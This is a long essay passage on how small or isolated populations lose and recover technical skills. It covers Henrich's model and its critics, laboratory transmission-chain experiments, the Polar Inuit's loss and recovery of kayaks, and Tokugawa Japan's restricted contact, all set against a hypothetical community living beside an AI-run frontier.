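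Henrich and colleagues reply that people can combine following the majority with copying the most skilled. A young hunter might pick out the three best hunters he knows and do whatever most of them do. They also cite a model by Laurent Lehmann and colleagues that tracks how many skills a population has, rather than how well people perform one. In that model, larger populations kept more skills even when people copied only their parents or copied at random, because small groups lost more skills by chance.

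### How often a pupil equals the master

Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Henrich's ratios were unrealistically high and greatly inflated the thresholds. Andersson and Read repeat his argument. On this view, small groups have enough good teachers. If the top 1% of people count as highly skilled, a population of 500 has five of them. If the top 5% count as very skilled, a band of 20 foragers should have one.

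This argument is flawed because rank is not the same as skill. A class of ten archers always has a top student, but in Henrich's example that student scores 88 and the grandmaster scored 150. The outcome depends on how many learners eventually equal or surpass the person they copied. About one in 3,000 does at a ratio of 8, and about one in 55 does at a ratio of 4. The threshold population is always a little over half the number of learners needed, on average, to produce one such person. If one apprentice in 20 matches the master, 11 learners are enough to sustain the craft, but if only one in 1,000 does, it takes about 560.

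Researchers could therefore test Read's complaint with good records of apprentices and their teachers. Henrich offered the archers, with their ratio of 6, as a plausible case, but his numbers don't fit his statement that most of the class would score between 20 and 40. That range requires a β no higher than about 13, which would raise the threshold from 227 to at least 4,500. Since a modest change in β alters the threshold about twentyfold, guesses about plausible values cannot settle the dispute.

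Henrich also argues that the high ratios result from his generous assumption that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person. If people copied someone less skilled, skills would decay at much lower ratios.

Other versions of the model give smaller thresholds. Andersson and Read report that Yutaka Kobayashi and Kenichi Aoki found a substantially lower threshold when they let generations overlap. Andersson and Petter Törnberg later modeled copying accuracy as well as population size, and found that size mattered only for groups of fewer than about 15. If so, size would not matter for the imagined region's thirty lens grinders, but it would for a community with 12 specialists in some essential field.

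Henrich and colleagues describe only one attempt to measure α and β, in which Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates suggested that weavers could plausibly lose skill if their instructors were not good enough. Tongans had already lost this technique after European contact, and people began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

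### Practice and crude but useful tools

Vaesen and colleagues point out that people can improve with practice. A community that has lost its most gifted members could therefore compensate by spending more time on learning. In Henrich's equation, more practice would reduce α. Among 800 learners, a skill with a ratio of 8 would stop decaying if practice cut the typical shortfall by about a tenth, which seems achievable. But the 12 specialists would have to cut it by two-thirds to preserve the hardest skill that 10,000 people could sustain.

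Read had suggested that people might sensibly give up skills that took too long to learn. Henrich replied that a young Tasmanian could not know how much practice a boomerang required if nobody on the island threw one. Even if a few people did, the learner would see the wallabies they killed but not their years of training. This is a good answer to the idea that people work out whether every skill is worth the time it takes to learn, but it does not show that extra practice would not preserve a skill.

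The two sides also disagree about what people do once their skill has declined. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease and then catches only 90. People might keep using their nets, since there are fewer people to feed, or eat more of something else. They would not have to switch to a simpler method, such as fishing with a hand line.

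Henrich and colleagues answer with the example of a bow. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows stop working rather than becoming 10% worse, and knowing how to shape a bow or feather an arrow is then useless. Whether losing a skill makes a product worse or useless depends on the craft. Slightly blurred spectacles are still worth wearing, but a community that forgot how to make clear glass would soon have no new spectacles.

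Henrich's equation also keeps α fixed as the skill declines, which leads to absurd results. A typical student of the archer who scores 88 should score about −32, worse than someone who has never touched a bow. Andersson and Read argue that a cruder technique may be easier to copy. If so, α would fall as the skill declined, and the decline could stop at a simpler technique that was still useful.

### Skills whose parts depend on one another

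Henrich defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, tried a definition from the social scientist Herbert Simon, in which a skill is complex if its parts strongly affect one another.

Their simulation represents a skill as a row of switches. How much each switch adds to performance depends on its own setting and on the settings of several others, so flipping one can reduce what others add. Each learner copies someone from the previous generation and is more likely to choose a better performer. During copying, each switch has some chance of flipping by mistake.

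When the skill was simple, groups of 500 had reliably improved more than groups of ten after 100 generations. As the researchers added switches, links between them and copying errors, the larger groups still produced better top performers, but they no longer consistently improved more than the small ones. Learners often copied the wrong people because good performers had become hard to distinguish from mediocre ones. Copying errors also kept undoing the improvements of earlier generations. With 50 switches and a 1% chance of error on each, almost 40% of copies contain at least one mistake.

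Henrich and colleagues reply that much of the simulation uses error rates so high that learners end up with nearly random settings, and nobody could build on earlier work in those conditions. They add that larger groups keep their advantage when everyone copies the best performer. The dispute about complexity is therefore largely the same as the dispute about whom people copy. But the simulation does show that more learners are not always enough. If most copies of a delicate procedure contain a ruinous mistake, a community would gain more from accurate copying than from extra apprentices.

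### Teaching, writing and recordings

Henrich's equation has no separate term for schools, books or films. Henrich and colleagues mention formal education as one way to make copying more accurate, and Andersson and Read also expect teaching to affect how well people learn. In the model, schools, books and films would work by changing α, β and whom people copy.

Good teaching reduces α, the typical shortfall among students. If it lowered a skill's α/β ratio from 8 to 7, the threshold would fall from about 1,670 learners to about 620. But students who take the same course also tend to do things the same way, which reduces β, the variety among them. If α and β both fell by half, the threshold would stay the same, although the skill would decay only half as fast. Standardised training could even raise the threshold if it reduced β by a larger proportion than α. A community with such training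 might lose its skills very slowly, perhaps too slowly for any one generation to notice.

A recording would let learners copy an expert who had died. Suppose the archers in a class of ten could learn as much from a film of the original grandmaster as from the grandmaster in person. The first class would still average only about 42 points, with a top score of about 88. But every later class would also learn from the grandmaster, who scored 150, so scores would fall no further.

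A film cannot correct a student's grip, so α would probably be higher than with a living teacher. But students could use the film whenever it taught them more than the best living archer could, which would keep the skill from falling below a certain level. That level would be low for a craft that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as lens grinding.

Contact with outsiders can also help by enlarging N. The 12 specialists could belong to a pool of thousands if they trained abroad and received visitors.

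An AI tutor from the frontier could do more than a film, because it could watch the student and correct their grip. It would keep α low while the community had access to it. If access ended, α would rise again and raise the threshold, perhaps when few human experts were left.

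## Laboratory groups that build or lose skills

Psychologists have tested the ideas behind Henrich's equation on small groups, mostly of students, since nobody can cut off a real society to check it. In a typical experiment, called a transmission chain, a few people learn a task, do it, and leave their work for the next few to learn from. Each set of newcomers counts as a generation, so ten generations can pass in about an hour.

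The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study how memories change as people pass them on. *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes a 1961 experiment in which Jacobs and Campbell planted people in small groups to exaggerate the strength of a visual illusion, then replaced them one by one with newcomers who didn't know about the trick. The exaggeration outlasted the last planted member by several generations, but it always died out eventually. Skills can also improve along a chain. In Caldwell and Millen's own chains of ten people, later members made paper planes that flew farther and spaghetti towers that stood taller.

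### Arrowheads, knots and jigsaws

In 2013, Maxime Derex and his co-workers tested whether larger groups make better tools. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then had 15 attempts at drawing one in a computer game. They could see how well other members of their group had done and copy one person's design. Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (2014) reports that only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the simple arrowhead and kept the complicated net from getting worse. Henrich's model predicts something similar. But the same students stayed for all 15 attempts, so no group had to pass its skills on to replacements.

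In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) used chains in which each newcomer could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. In one experiment, people had to draw a symbol with complicated image-editing software. Over ten generations, skill rose steadily among those with five predecessors but did not improve among those with one. The other experiment is closer to the situation of a sheltered community because it began with experts, a first generation trained to tie difficult knots. Later generations lost the skill faster if each learner had only one predecessor. By the final generation of both experiments, everyone with five predecessors was more skilled than anyone with one.

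Kempe and Mesoudi arranged 80 students in ten chains of four generations and gave each student 12 minutes to work on a 100-piece jigsaw without a picture of the finished puzzle. Everyone started from scratch but could look at either one or three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation. The average number of pieces joined rose over the generations among students who saw three puzzles, but not among those who saw one. The one-puzzle chains had only five people per generation in total, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

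The learners in Muthukrishna's experiments mostly copied the best of their five predecessors, as Henrich's model assumes. The jigsaw students seem to have benefited from being in larger groups by combining parts that different people had worked out instead. By 2020, Derex and Mesoudi had counted five experiments, from four research teams, in which larger groups did better.

### Paper planes that stopped improving

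*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result from an experiment in which 543 students folded paper planes. In each of eight generations, students inspected the planes of one, two or four predecessors before folding their own. Among students who saw one plane, the average flight grew by 1.21 metres between the first generation and the eighth. It grew by 0.22 metres among those who saw two and shrank by 0.23 metres among those who saw four, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet the larger groups started with an advantage, because their planes varied more and the best of their early planes flew farther.

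Fay and colleagues think the students had too much to keep in mind. People can hold about four items in working memory, and a plane, its flight distance and the way to fold it already make three. To test this, they had judges compare photographs of planes from successive generations. In every condition, students copied successful planes more closely than unsuccessful ones, but they copied less closely overall when they had seen more planes. The larger groups also made planes with more folds, so the students may have been mixing designs into planes that were harder to copy. Fay and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

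Caldwell and Millen had already found a similar result with 300 people in 30 chains. Planes improved when builders could watch one or two others, but did not clearly improve when they could watch three. Caldwell and Millen suspected that builders in the largest groups had too little time, because a new builder replaced an old one every 100 seconds. Fay and colleagues gave students the same amount of time with each plane no matter how many they saw, so a lack of time does not explain the later result.

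Derex and Mesoudi object that the students had to study every plane, good or bad, for 90 seconds, whereas people in Henrich's model choose whom to learn from. Fay and colleagues removed that choice to isolate the effect of numbers. The two sides are therefore testing different claims, and their results are compatible. Extra people help when learners can find the best person to copy and ignore the rest, as they could in the arrowhead and knot experiments. Fay and colleagues also cite experiments on invented languages, in which larger groups did better when their members met in pairs and judged only one partner's signals at a time.

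The best teacher is easier to identify in some crafts than in others. An apprentice lens grinder can see whose customers come back to complain. An apprentice surgeon might need years of records to tell a skilful teacher from one who happened to treat healthier patients, and a sheltered community with few surgeons would build up those records slowly.

### Hard tasks and hidden steps

The choice of task also matters. Every correctly placed jigsaw piece brings a puzzle closer to completion, so students lose nothing by combining three people's work, but a paper plane made from halves of two good ones may fly worse than either. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture*, a review of such experiments, accepts that conclusions about what cumulative culture requires will depend partly on the task, and recommends varying the task deliberately.

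*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson, 2017) compared ways of learning to tie knots. Some people saw only a finished knot, some also saw the steps, and some could interact with a partner who had already mastered it. The partner helped people learn the most complex knots but made no difference for simpler ones. A library of samples and diagrams might therefore preserve a community's easier skills, but would be a poor substitute for a teacher of the hardest ones.

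Seeing a product without seeing how it was made is a bigger handicap when one invention depends on another. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had 300 students play a 45-minute computer game in which they combined raw materials into tools and used the tools to make totem poles. People playing alone averaged 181 points. Groups of six averaged 1,461 if members could look up how the others had made each tool, but 654 if they could see only which tools the others had. Nobody in the groups that saw only the tools beat the best lone player. A sheltered community that imported machines without the methods for making them would similarly learn something from knowing what was possible, but would have to work out the steps for itself.

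Practice can make up for some of the lost chance to learn from others. Fay and colleagues also asked some students to fold eight planes each without seeing anyone else's. Their flights lengthened by 1.38 metres, about as much as in the best chains, where each person folded only one plane. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, argue that such comparisons are rarely fair to either side. Lone learners remember everything they have tried, whereas a chain loses part of that knowledge at every handover, but lone learners may also get bored over a long session. In their own experiment, 570 people played the totem game alone, in chains of four or in groups of two or four. Scores rose along the chains, and larger groups did better than smaller ones.

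### Groups that meet now and then

The experiments on group size do not settle how much contact a group should have with others. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. The best mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines, A and B. After three discoveries on each line, players could go further only by combining ingredients from both.

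The students worked in 24 groups of six and had 72 attempts each. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. The other groups each worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts. After that, one student at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their original pair.

| Groups that made the third discovery | Fully connected (of 12) | Partly connected (of 12) |
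|---|---|---|
| On line A | 6 | 11 |
| On line B | 4 | 8 |
| On both lines | 0 | 7 |

The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but their members quickly copied whoever was ahead, so they all followed the same line. On average, these groups found their best remedy by the 35th attempt. In the divided groups, separate pairs often followed different lines, and visitors later brought those lines together. All seven groups that completed both lines combined them.

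Five divided groups failed. In three, all the pairs happened to choose the same line. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but after a visit the less successful pairs abandoned their own work and copied the visitors.

This suggests that a community with limited contact could do better than one with a fully open border, but the result depends on several conditions. The researchers designed the game so that progress required both lines. In their earlier totem game, which had no such requirement, three linked pairs scored about as well as six fully connected players. The pairs in Montpellier were also equals who worked at the same pace. An AI-run frontier might explore both lines before a sheltered community had finished one, and people would then have good reason to drop their own methods, as the pairs in the two failed groups did.

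Players in the remedy game also could not forget a discovery, because they could look up the recipe with a click. Derex and Boyd warn that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose more skills and make discoveries more slowly. Derex and Mesoudi add that hard skills usually take repeated demonstrations to learn, so they may need much denser contact than easy ones. A visitor who could share a chemical recipe in an afternoon might have to stay for years to teach surgery.

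Using computer simulations, Bluet, Osiurak and Reynaud (2024) found in *Innovation rate and population structure moderate the effect of population size* that population size matters mainly in small populations, and matters less when people innovate often. If that holds for real societies, a sheltered community that avoided new technology would depend more on its numbers than one with an active research university. In the simulations of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the average payoff was highest with a moderate number of links between people, but the highest level of development kept rising as links were added. The best amount of contact may therefore depend on whether a community cares more about how its typical member does or how advanced its best work is.

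### Strategies discovered by machines

People in a sheltered community might also learn from the AI systems outside it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people can preserve a machine's discovery after the machine is gone. They recruited 1,155 people online and formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines.

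Players made ten moves through a network of linked positions, gaining or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early, which opened links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, and only one of the 600 players in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. A program that learned by trial and error found it in about five minutes, after 20,000 practice games.

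Later players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. About 87% chose the top scorer. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people in every later generation learned the strategy. The other six learned it and then lost it. On average, the populations that started with machines outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the first generation after the machines and by about 229 in the last.

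People can therefore learn a skill from a machine and teach it to one another. But groups of eight often lose the skill within four generations, even when it is easy to copy and clearly better. A larger population would be less likely to lose it by chance.

Brinkmann and colleagues also had trouble finding a suitable task. In pilot experiments, people discovered simple strategies without help but could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Go players have improved by studying the moves of the program AlphaGo. Scientists use AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes but have not gained a comparable new intuition from it. If most of the frontier's discoveries resemble AlphaFold's, a sheltered community could benefit from them for generations without learning how to make any.

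People can also pass on a working method without knowing why it works. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing* (2019) describes an experiment in which 14 chains of five people adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of them did not improve. By contrast, when Brinkmann's team asked players to explain their approach, 30% to 50% of each later generation in the populations that started with machines mentioned deliberately accepting losses. The difference matters for oversight capacity because inspectors who know only that a procedure has always worked may not recognise the conditions in which it would fail.

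Other researchers have begun to put people and AI systems in the same chain. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026), a person does one of four jobs (planning, writing, reviewing or revising a text) and AI agents do the other three. This design is suited to finding out where a person contributes most to the finished text, but not whether people could still write without the agents.

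### A few minutes and a few pence

Most of these tasks took less than an hour. *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* notes that flint knapping, one of the oldest human crafts, takes years of training to master. Students with 12 minutes for a jigsaw cannot make up for a poor teacher by practising, so the experiments may exaggerate how quickly small groups lose skills. But the experiments may also understate the danger, because tasks like tying a knot are much easier than skills like repairing a heart valve.

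The largest group in any of these experiments had 16 members. A group that size can reasonably stand in for a community's dozen specialists in some essential field, but not for a pool of learners that shrinks from 4,000 to 800. Online games may offer a larger test. Velez's *Games as a window into large-scale social phenomena* describes data on 22,011 players of One Hour One Life, who formed 2,700 communities and built technology from nothing, in some cases over many generations.

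The players in these games also had little at stake. Caldwell and Millen paid their plane builders an extra ten pence for every metre their planes flew, which came to about 60 pence each. A town whose only midwife was about to retire would have a much stronger reason to find her an apprentice.

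## Lost canoes and kayaks in the Pacific and the Arctic

People on a small island need boats to fish, trade and visit relatives, yet some Pacific islanders stopped making seaworthy canoes. The British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described several cases in *The Disappearance of Useful Arts* (1912), which he wrote to challenge the common assumption that people never give up something so useful. The Polar Inuit of northwestern Greenland lost the kayak and the bow and went without them for decades, until migrants reintroduced both in the 1860s.

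### The death of the canoe-makers

Rivers reported that the people of the Torres Islands, in the far north of what is now Vanuatu, had no canoes and moved between islands on craft too flimsy for the open sea. Their ancestors must have had better boats to reach the islands. The people of the Banks Islands, just to the south, had also lost their seaworthy canoes but had partly regained them. In Mangareva, in eastern Polynesia, rafts had replaced canoes.

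Rivers rejected the simplest explanation, a shortage of materials, because suitable timber still grew on islands that had lost the canoe. Mangareva is the weakest case for his argument, since its people cleared most of their forest, although a big raft also takes a lot of wood. A declining need for boats may explain why some canoe designs died out on large, fertile islands such as Hawaii and New Zealand, where people may have depended less on the sea. It can hardly explain the loss in the Torres Islands, where people still had channels to cross and fish to catch.

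Rivers looked instead at who was allowed to build canoes. In many parts of Oceania, only a small group of specialists built them, and a war or an epidemic could kill the whole group. Their neighbours had watched them work and might have managed a rough copy, but few people would have trusted a canoe made without the specialists' rites, which were meant to protect passengers from ghosts and other dangers.

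On this account, a craft can continue without decline until the few people who practise it die within a short time of one another, unlike the slow decay in Henrich's model. A modern community could face a secular version of this problem. If its only licensed eye surgeon died, an experienced nurse might know most of the operation but not be allowed to perform it.

The loss of wheel coiling in the ancient Levant is better dated. Henrich and colleagues cite research by Valentine Roux on this method, in which a potter builds a vessel from coils of clay and shapes it on a turning wheel. In the fifth and third millennia BCE, a few specialists used it to make pots for an elite. It was more efficient than shaping pots entirely by hand, as most potters did, but it disappeared at the end of both periods when upheavals ruined the patrons. The specialists may have outlived their craft, since losing their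 customers was enough to end it. Wheel coiling lasted only after many more potters had learned it.

### Forty-five years without kayaks

The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, live farther north than any other indigenous people. When the British captain John Ross reached them in 1818, they told his interpreter that they had never met Westerners. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016) reports that by then they had no kayaks or bows and arrows. They also lacked the fishing spears that other Inuit used.

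Without boats, they stayed on land in summer and ate food they had stored in spring, as Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10* describes. They could not hunt caribou without bows, so they lived mainly on sea mammals. They adapted, but their numbers were falling, and by the early 1860s only about 140 remained, according to ExplorersWeb's *An Inuit Shaman and a Great Migration that Ended in Murder*. With the discounts Henrich used for Tasmania, 140 people would supply about 28 learners for a typical craft, close to the thirty lens grinders in the imagined region of 2060.

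Yet groups of this size could maintain some complex technology. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read 2012) points out that the Polar Inuit and the Angmagssalik Inuit of east Greenland both made complex implements, although neither had more than a few hundred people to learn from. The Polar Inuit therefore don't fully support either side of the dispute over Henrich's model, because they lost three important tools, as the model would suggest, but kept making others that should have been just as vulnerable.

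### Disease, ice or scarce wood

In most accounts, disease caused the loss. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, think a massive epidemic probably caused a sudden fall in population, and that the loss of the tools was related to it. People retelling the story often date this epidemic to the 1820s and say it killed the older people who knew how to build kayaks. That date is too late if the kayaks had already gone by 1818. An earlier epidemic is possible, but it would have had to reach people who had never met Europeans, perhaps through other Inuit, and nobody would have written down who died.

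The remains of one kayak have helped to narrow the date. The Danish geologist Lauge Koch found them in 1921 at Morris Bay in Washington Land, also in northwestern Greenland. In *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015) report surprisingly recent radiocarbon dates for pieces of caribou antler from the kayak, and argue that local people built and used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. If so, some of the people Ross met may have had grandparents who hunted from kayaks. But *The Morris Bay Kayak* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen 2016), a fuller study of the same boat, still calls the loss "apparent" and describes the role of kayak hunting in Inughuit history as poorly understood.

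Cold is the main rival explanation. The Little Ice Age, a cool period that lasted several hundred years, ended only in the nineteenth century. More sea ice would have left fewer weeks when a kayak was useful, and people who seldom built kayaks would have had few chances to teach their children how. But sea ice does not explain why the Polar Inuit gave up the bow. The Morris Bay kayak also suggests that people kept kayaking through most of the cold period, and the Polar Inuit took it up again in the 1860s, when the climate was still cold.

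Scarce wood could explain the loss of both kayaks and bows, because both need wood and no trees grow that far north. Ships that visited after 1818 may have brought more wood, which would have made the later revival easier. If ice or scarce wood had already reduced kayak-building to a few families, an epidemic could have ended it by killing only those builders.

### Migrants who stayed

Contact with outsiders was not enough to bring the kayak back. Ross's interpreter, Hans Zakaeus, was an Inuk from West Greenland, where people had kayaks. Whalers and explorers visited the Polar Inuit more and more often after 1818, though most meetings were short until the 1850s, when the American explorer Elisha Kent Kane wintered in the region. The Polar Inuit traded with these visitors but still had no kayaks.

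The people who brought them back were fugitives. Qitdlarssuaq, a shaman from Baffin Island, had killed a man in the 1830s and moved north to escape revenge by the man's family. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Qitdlarssuaq* says he probably heard of the Polar Inuit in 1853, from the interpreter of a British naval officer searching for the lost explorer John Franklin. In Inuit tradition, he learned of them in visions. In 1859, he left Devon Island with about 50 people, travelling by dog sled and carrying kayaks. At least 24 turned back. The rest met a Polar Inuit man near Etah around 1863 and settled among his people.

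About 25 newcomers thus restored the kayak, the bow and the fish spear to a population of about 140, and married into it. A century later, about 38% of the population could trace some ancestry to the migrants, according to research that LeMoine and colleagues cite. Qitdlarssuaq and about 21 followers set out for home in 1873, so the main period of teaching may have lasted only ten years. He died on the journey, and the five followers who survived it returned to Greenland and stayed.

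The years are uncertain because the accounts conflict, and the Danish ethnologist Knud Rasmussen interviewed survivors only in 1905, more than forty years after the migrants arrived. But even if the dates are off by several years, the Polar Inuit recovered the tools in much less time than they had spent without them. Unlike the Tongan weavers, who had a museum specimen, the Polar Inuit had living teachers who had used kayaks all their lives and who stayed long enough to pass on skills that people can't learn from looking at a finished boat.

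A sheltered community could recover a skill this way only if people elsewhere still practised it, as the Inuit of Baffin Island had never stopped building kayaks. If every human community had handed a craft over to machines, the knowledge would have to come from archives or from the machines, and a machine might do the job in a way that people could not copy.

The Polar Inuit's other skills survived contact with outsiders who had more advanced technology. Archaeologists working with LeMoine and Darwent excavated two winter houses at Iita (also spelled Etah), occupied at various times between the mid-nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The residents had acquired guns, iron for knives and some cloth, and the animal bones showed that firearms and the fur trade had changed the proportions of the animals they hunted. But they still lived mainly on walrus and dovekies, a small seabird. From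 1910, a trading station gave them a reliable supply of imported goods, including some they could not have made themselves.

The outsiders also needed the Inughuit. The American explorer Robert Peary took about 20 Inughuit families, nearly a quarter of the region's population, on each of his polar expeditions of 1905 and 1908. He relied on the men to hunt and drive sledges and on the women to sew the fur clothing that kept everyone alive. This demand rewarded people who were good at those skills. People living beside an AI-run frontier might be unable to make anything that outsiders needed.

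### Counting tools in many societies

A researcher can choose a single case to suit a theory, so other researchers have compared many societies. They usually count each society's food-getting tools, and the parts in those tools, to see whether larger populations have more of either.

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing gear of ten island societies around the time of early European contact and rated each society's contact with other islands as high or low. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Across the ten societies, larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Contact with other islands may also have helped. Yap, with high contact, had 43 kinds of tool, while Santa Cruz, with low contact and a somewhat smaller population, had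 24. But ten societies are too few to separate the effects of contact and population size with much confidence, and Read denies that the Oceanian data support Henrich's model at all.

By contrast, Mark Collard and his co-workers examined 20 hunter-gatherer peoples from around the world and found no effect of population size on how elaborate their tools were. Instead, peoples at greater risk of running out of food had more elaborate tools, perhaps because a specialised tool can help them get enough food in a bad season. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a similar result from Collard's team for North American peoples of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries.

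In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), the team then studied 40 groups that grew crops or kept animals, from the small island of Tikopia to Korea. Differences in population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. Rainfall and temperature, used as proxies for the risk of food shortage, explained almost none of the remaining variation.

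Collard and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference between farmers and foragers. Farmers' tools may depend more on population size, and foragers' tools more on risk. Foragers may also share knowledge more freely, which would make up for their small numbers. Or population size may start to matter only at around 12,000 people, the size of the largest forager group in their earlier sample. This last idea is hard to reconcile with Henrich's equation, in which an extra learner makes the most difference when learners are few.

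In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues reviewed only studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as climate or how often people moved camp. Of the eight, two supported an effect of population size (the Oceanian one and the one on 40 food-producing groups) and six did not. Four of the six found that only environmental risk mattered.

They also doubt that the two favourable studies support Henrich's explanation, because neither controlled for specialisation. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can spend years on one difficult craft. Specialists could make a society's tools more complex even though each craft then has fewer people to learn from. If specialists explain the results, a sheltered community would need enough people to feed its surgeons and lens grinders while they trained, and the number of learners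 in each craft would matter less.

### Whose neighbours count

Henrich and colleagues replied that the unfavourable studies should have used each group's effective population instead of its census figure. One of the studies treated nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups in western North America as separate populations. But the Shoshone groups intermarried and formed alliances, and two that the data source lists separately spoke the same language and had very similar cultures. Farther west, the Yurok, Karok and Hupa used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare treating such groups as separate populations to counting the kinds of tools in different American cities and expecting larger cities to have more.

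The census figures were also unreliable. Most of the unfavourable studies took them from one book by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of Binford's figures with those of another researcher, Martin Baumhoff, and only one matched.

| People | Binford's figure | Baumhoff's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Yuki | 750 | 750 |
| Hupa | 1,000 | 1,475 |
| Wappo | 1,170 | 4,600 |
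| North Foothills Yokuts | 360 | 3,900 |
| Mono Lake Paiute | 170 | 7,032 |

Errors this large could hide a real effect. Henrich and colleagues add that three of the six unfavourable studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test. On that basis, there are two favourable studies and about three unfavourable ones.

They also cite evidence that Polynesian languages with more speakers gained new words faster, that those with fewer speakers lost words faster, and that larger cities produce more patents. Language is a good test because it usually spreads between groups less freely than tools do, but losing a word for something is much less serious than losing the ability to make it.

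Collard's team answered the complaint about census figures by noting that their study of food producers also used ethnographers' raw population estimates and still found an effect. Henrich and colleagues respond that those 40 groups were more distinct from one another. Many had their own language and married among themselves, and some lived on islands or behind mountains, so a census came closer to the number of people who shared knowledge.

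The reply is persuasive about the western North American data, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If unmeasured contact can explain away every unfavourable result, only isolated peoples can properly test it, and the record contains few of them.

Since 2016, researchers have mostly simulated contact between groups instead of comparing more real societies. In *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) simulated an isolated population of 200 people who invented and forgot tools according to simple rules. The population settled at about 40 tools. They then connected it to a population of 400, with roughly one person moving between the two every few hundred time steps. The smaller population's total rose to about 135 tools, including about 55 that the larger population did not use. An isolated population would need about 370 people to maintain 135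 tools.

A visit that rare could easily go unrecorded, which supports the view that a census is a poor guide. It also means researchers may never be able to measure contact well enough to settle the dispute with historical data.

With more frequent contact, a population that forgot a tool soon relearned it from the other, and the tool disappeared for good only if both forgot it at almost the same time. Ben-Oren and colleagues call this "cultural rescue", and the return of the kayak to northwestern Greenland closely fits the description. They warn that the effect would be weaker if the same conditions made both populations forget the same things. Two sheltered communities that bought their medicines from the same AI-run frontier might well forget the same parts of pharmacy.

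How long the benefits last depends on how often newcomers arrive. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) simulated populations in which a single migrant could set off a burst of new tools, because people combined the migrant's technologies with their own. If no one else arrived, the population gradually lost the new tools and returned to its old level. Regular migration kept the number of tools high. Each simulated population had only 25 members, so it would have lost tools quickly, but a sheltered community's smallest crafts might have no more practitioners than that.

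## Tokugawa Japan under restricted contact

The Tokugawa shoguns, military leaders who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, cut most of the country's ties with the outside world in the 1630s and kept them cut for more than two centuries, while Europe industrialised. Japan had about 17 million people in 1600 and 31 million by 1721, far above any plausible threshold population for a widely practised craft. It also had printed books, big cities and a small but steady supply of news from abroad. Japan therefore resembled a large sheltered community with libraries much more closely than Tasmania or northwestern Greenland did, although it had no rich neighbour supplying its goods.

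### What the edicts closed

The shoguns distrusted Catholic missionaries, who had made many converts, and the regional lords, or daimyo, who could use foreign trade to gain money, weapons and allies. In 1633 the government forbade Japanese people to go abroad without its permission, and two years later it banned overseas travel altogether. After a rebellion by Christians in 1637 and 1638, it also shut out the Portuguese, who had brought the missionaries. It let the Dutch stay because they were willing to trade without preaching, but in 1641 it moved them to Dejima, a tiny artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

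Nagasaki also received Chinese merchants, and three daimyo handled the rest of Japan's foreign contacts. The lord of Tsushima, an island between Japan and Korea, traded with the Koreans through a station at Busan. The lord of Satsuma, in the south, dealt with the Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa), which also traded with China. The lord of Matsumae, in the north, dealt with the Ainu people of what is now Hokkaido.

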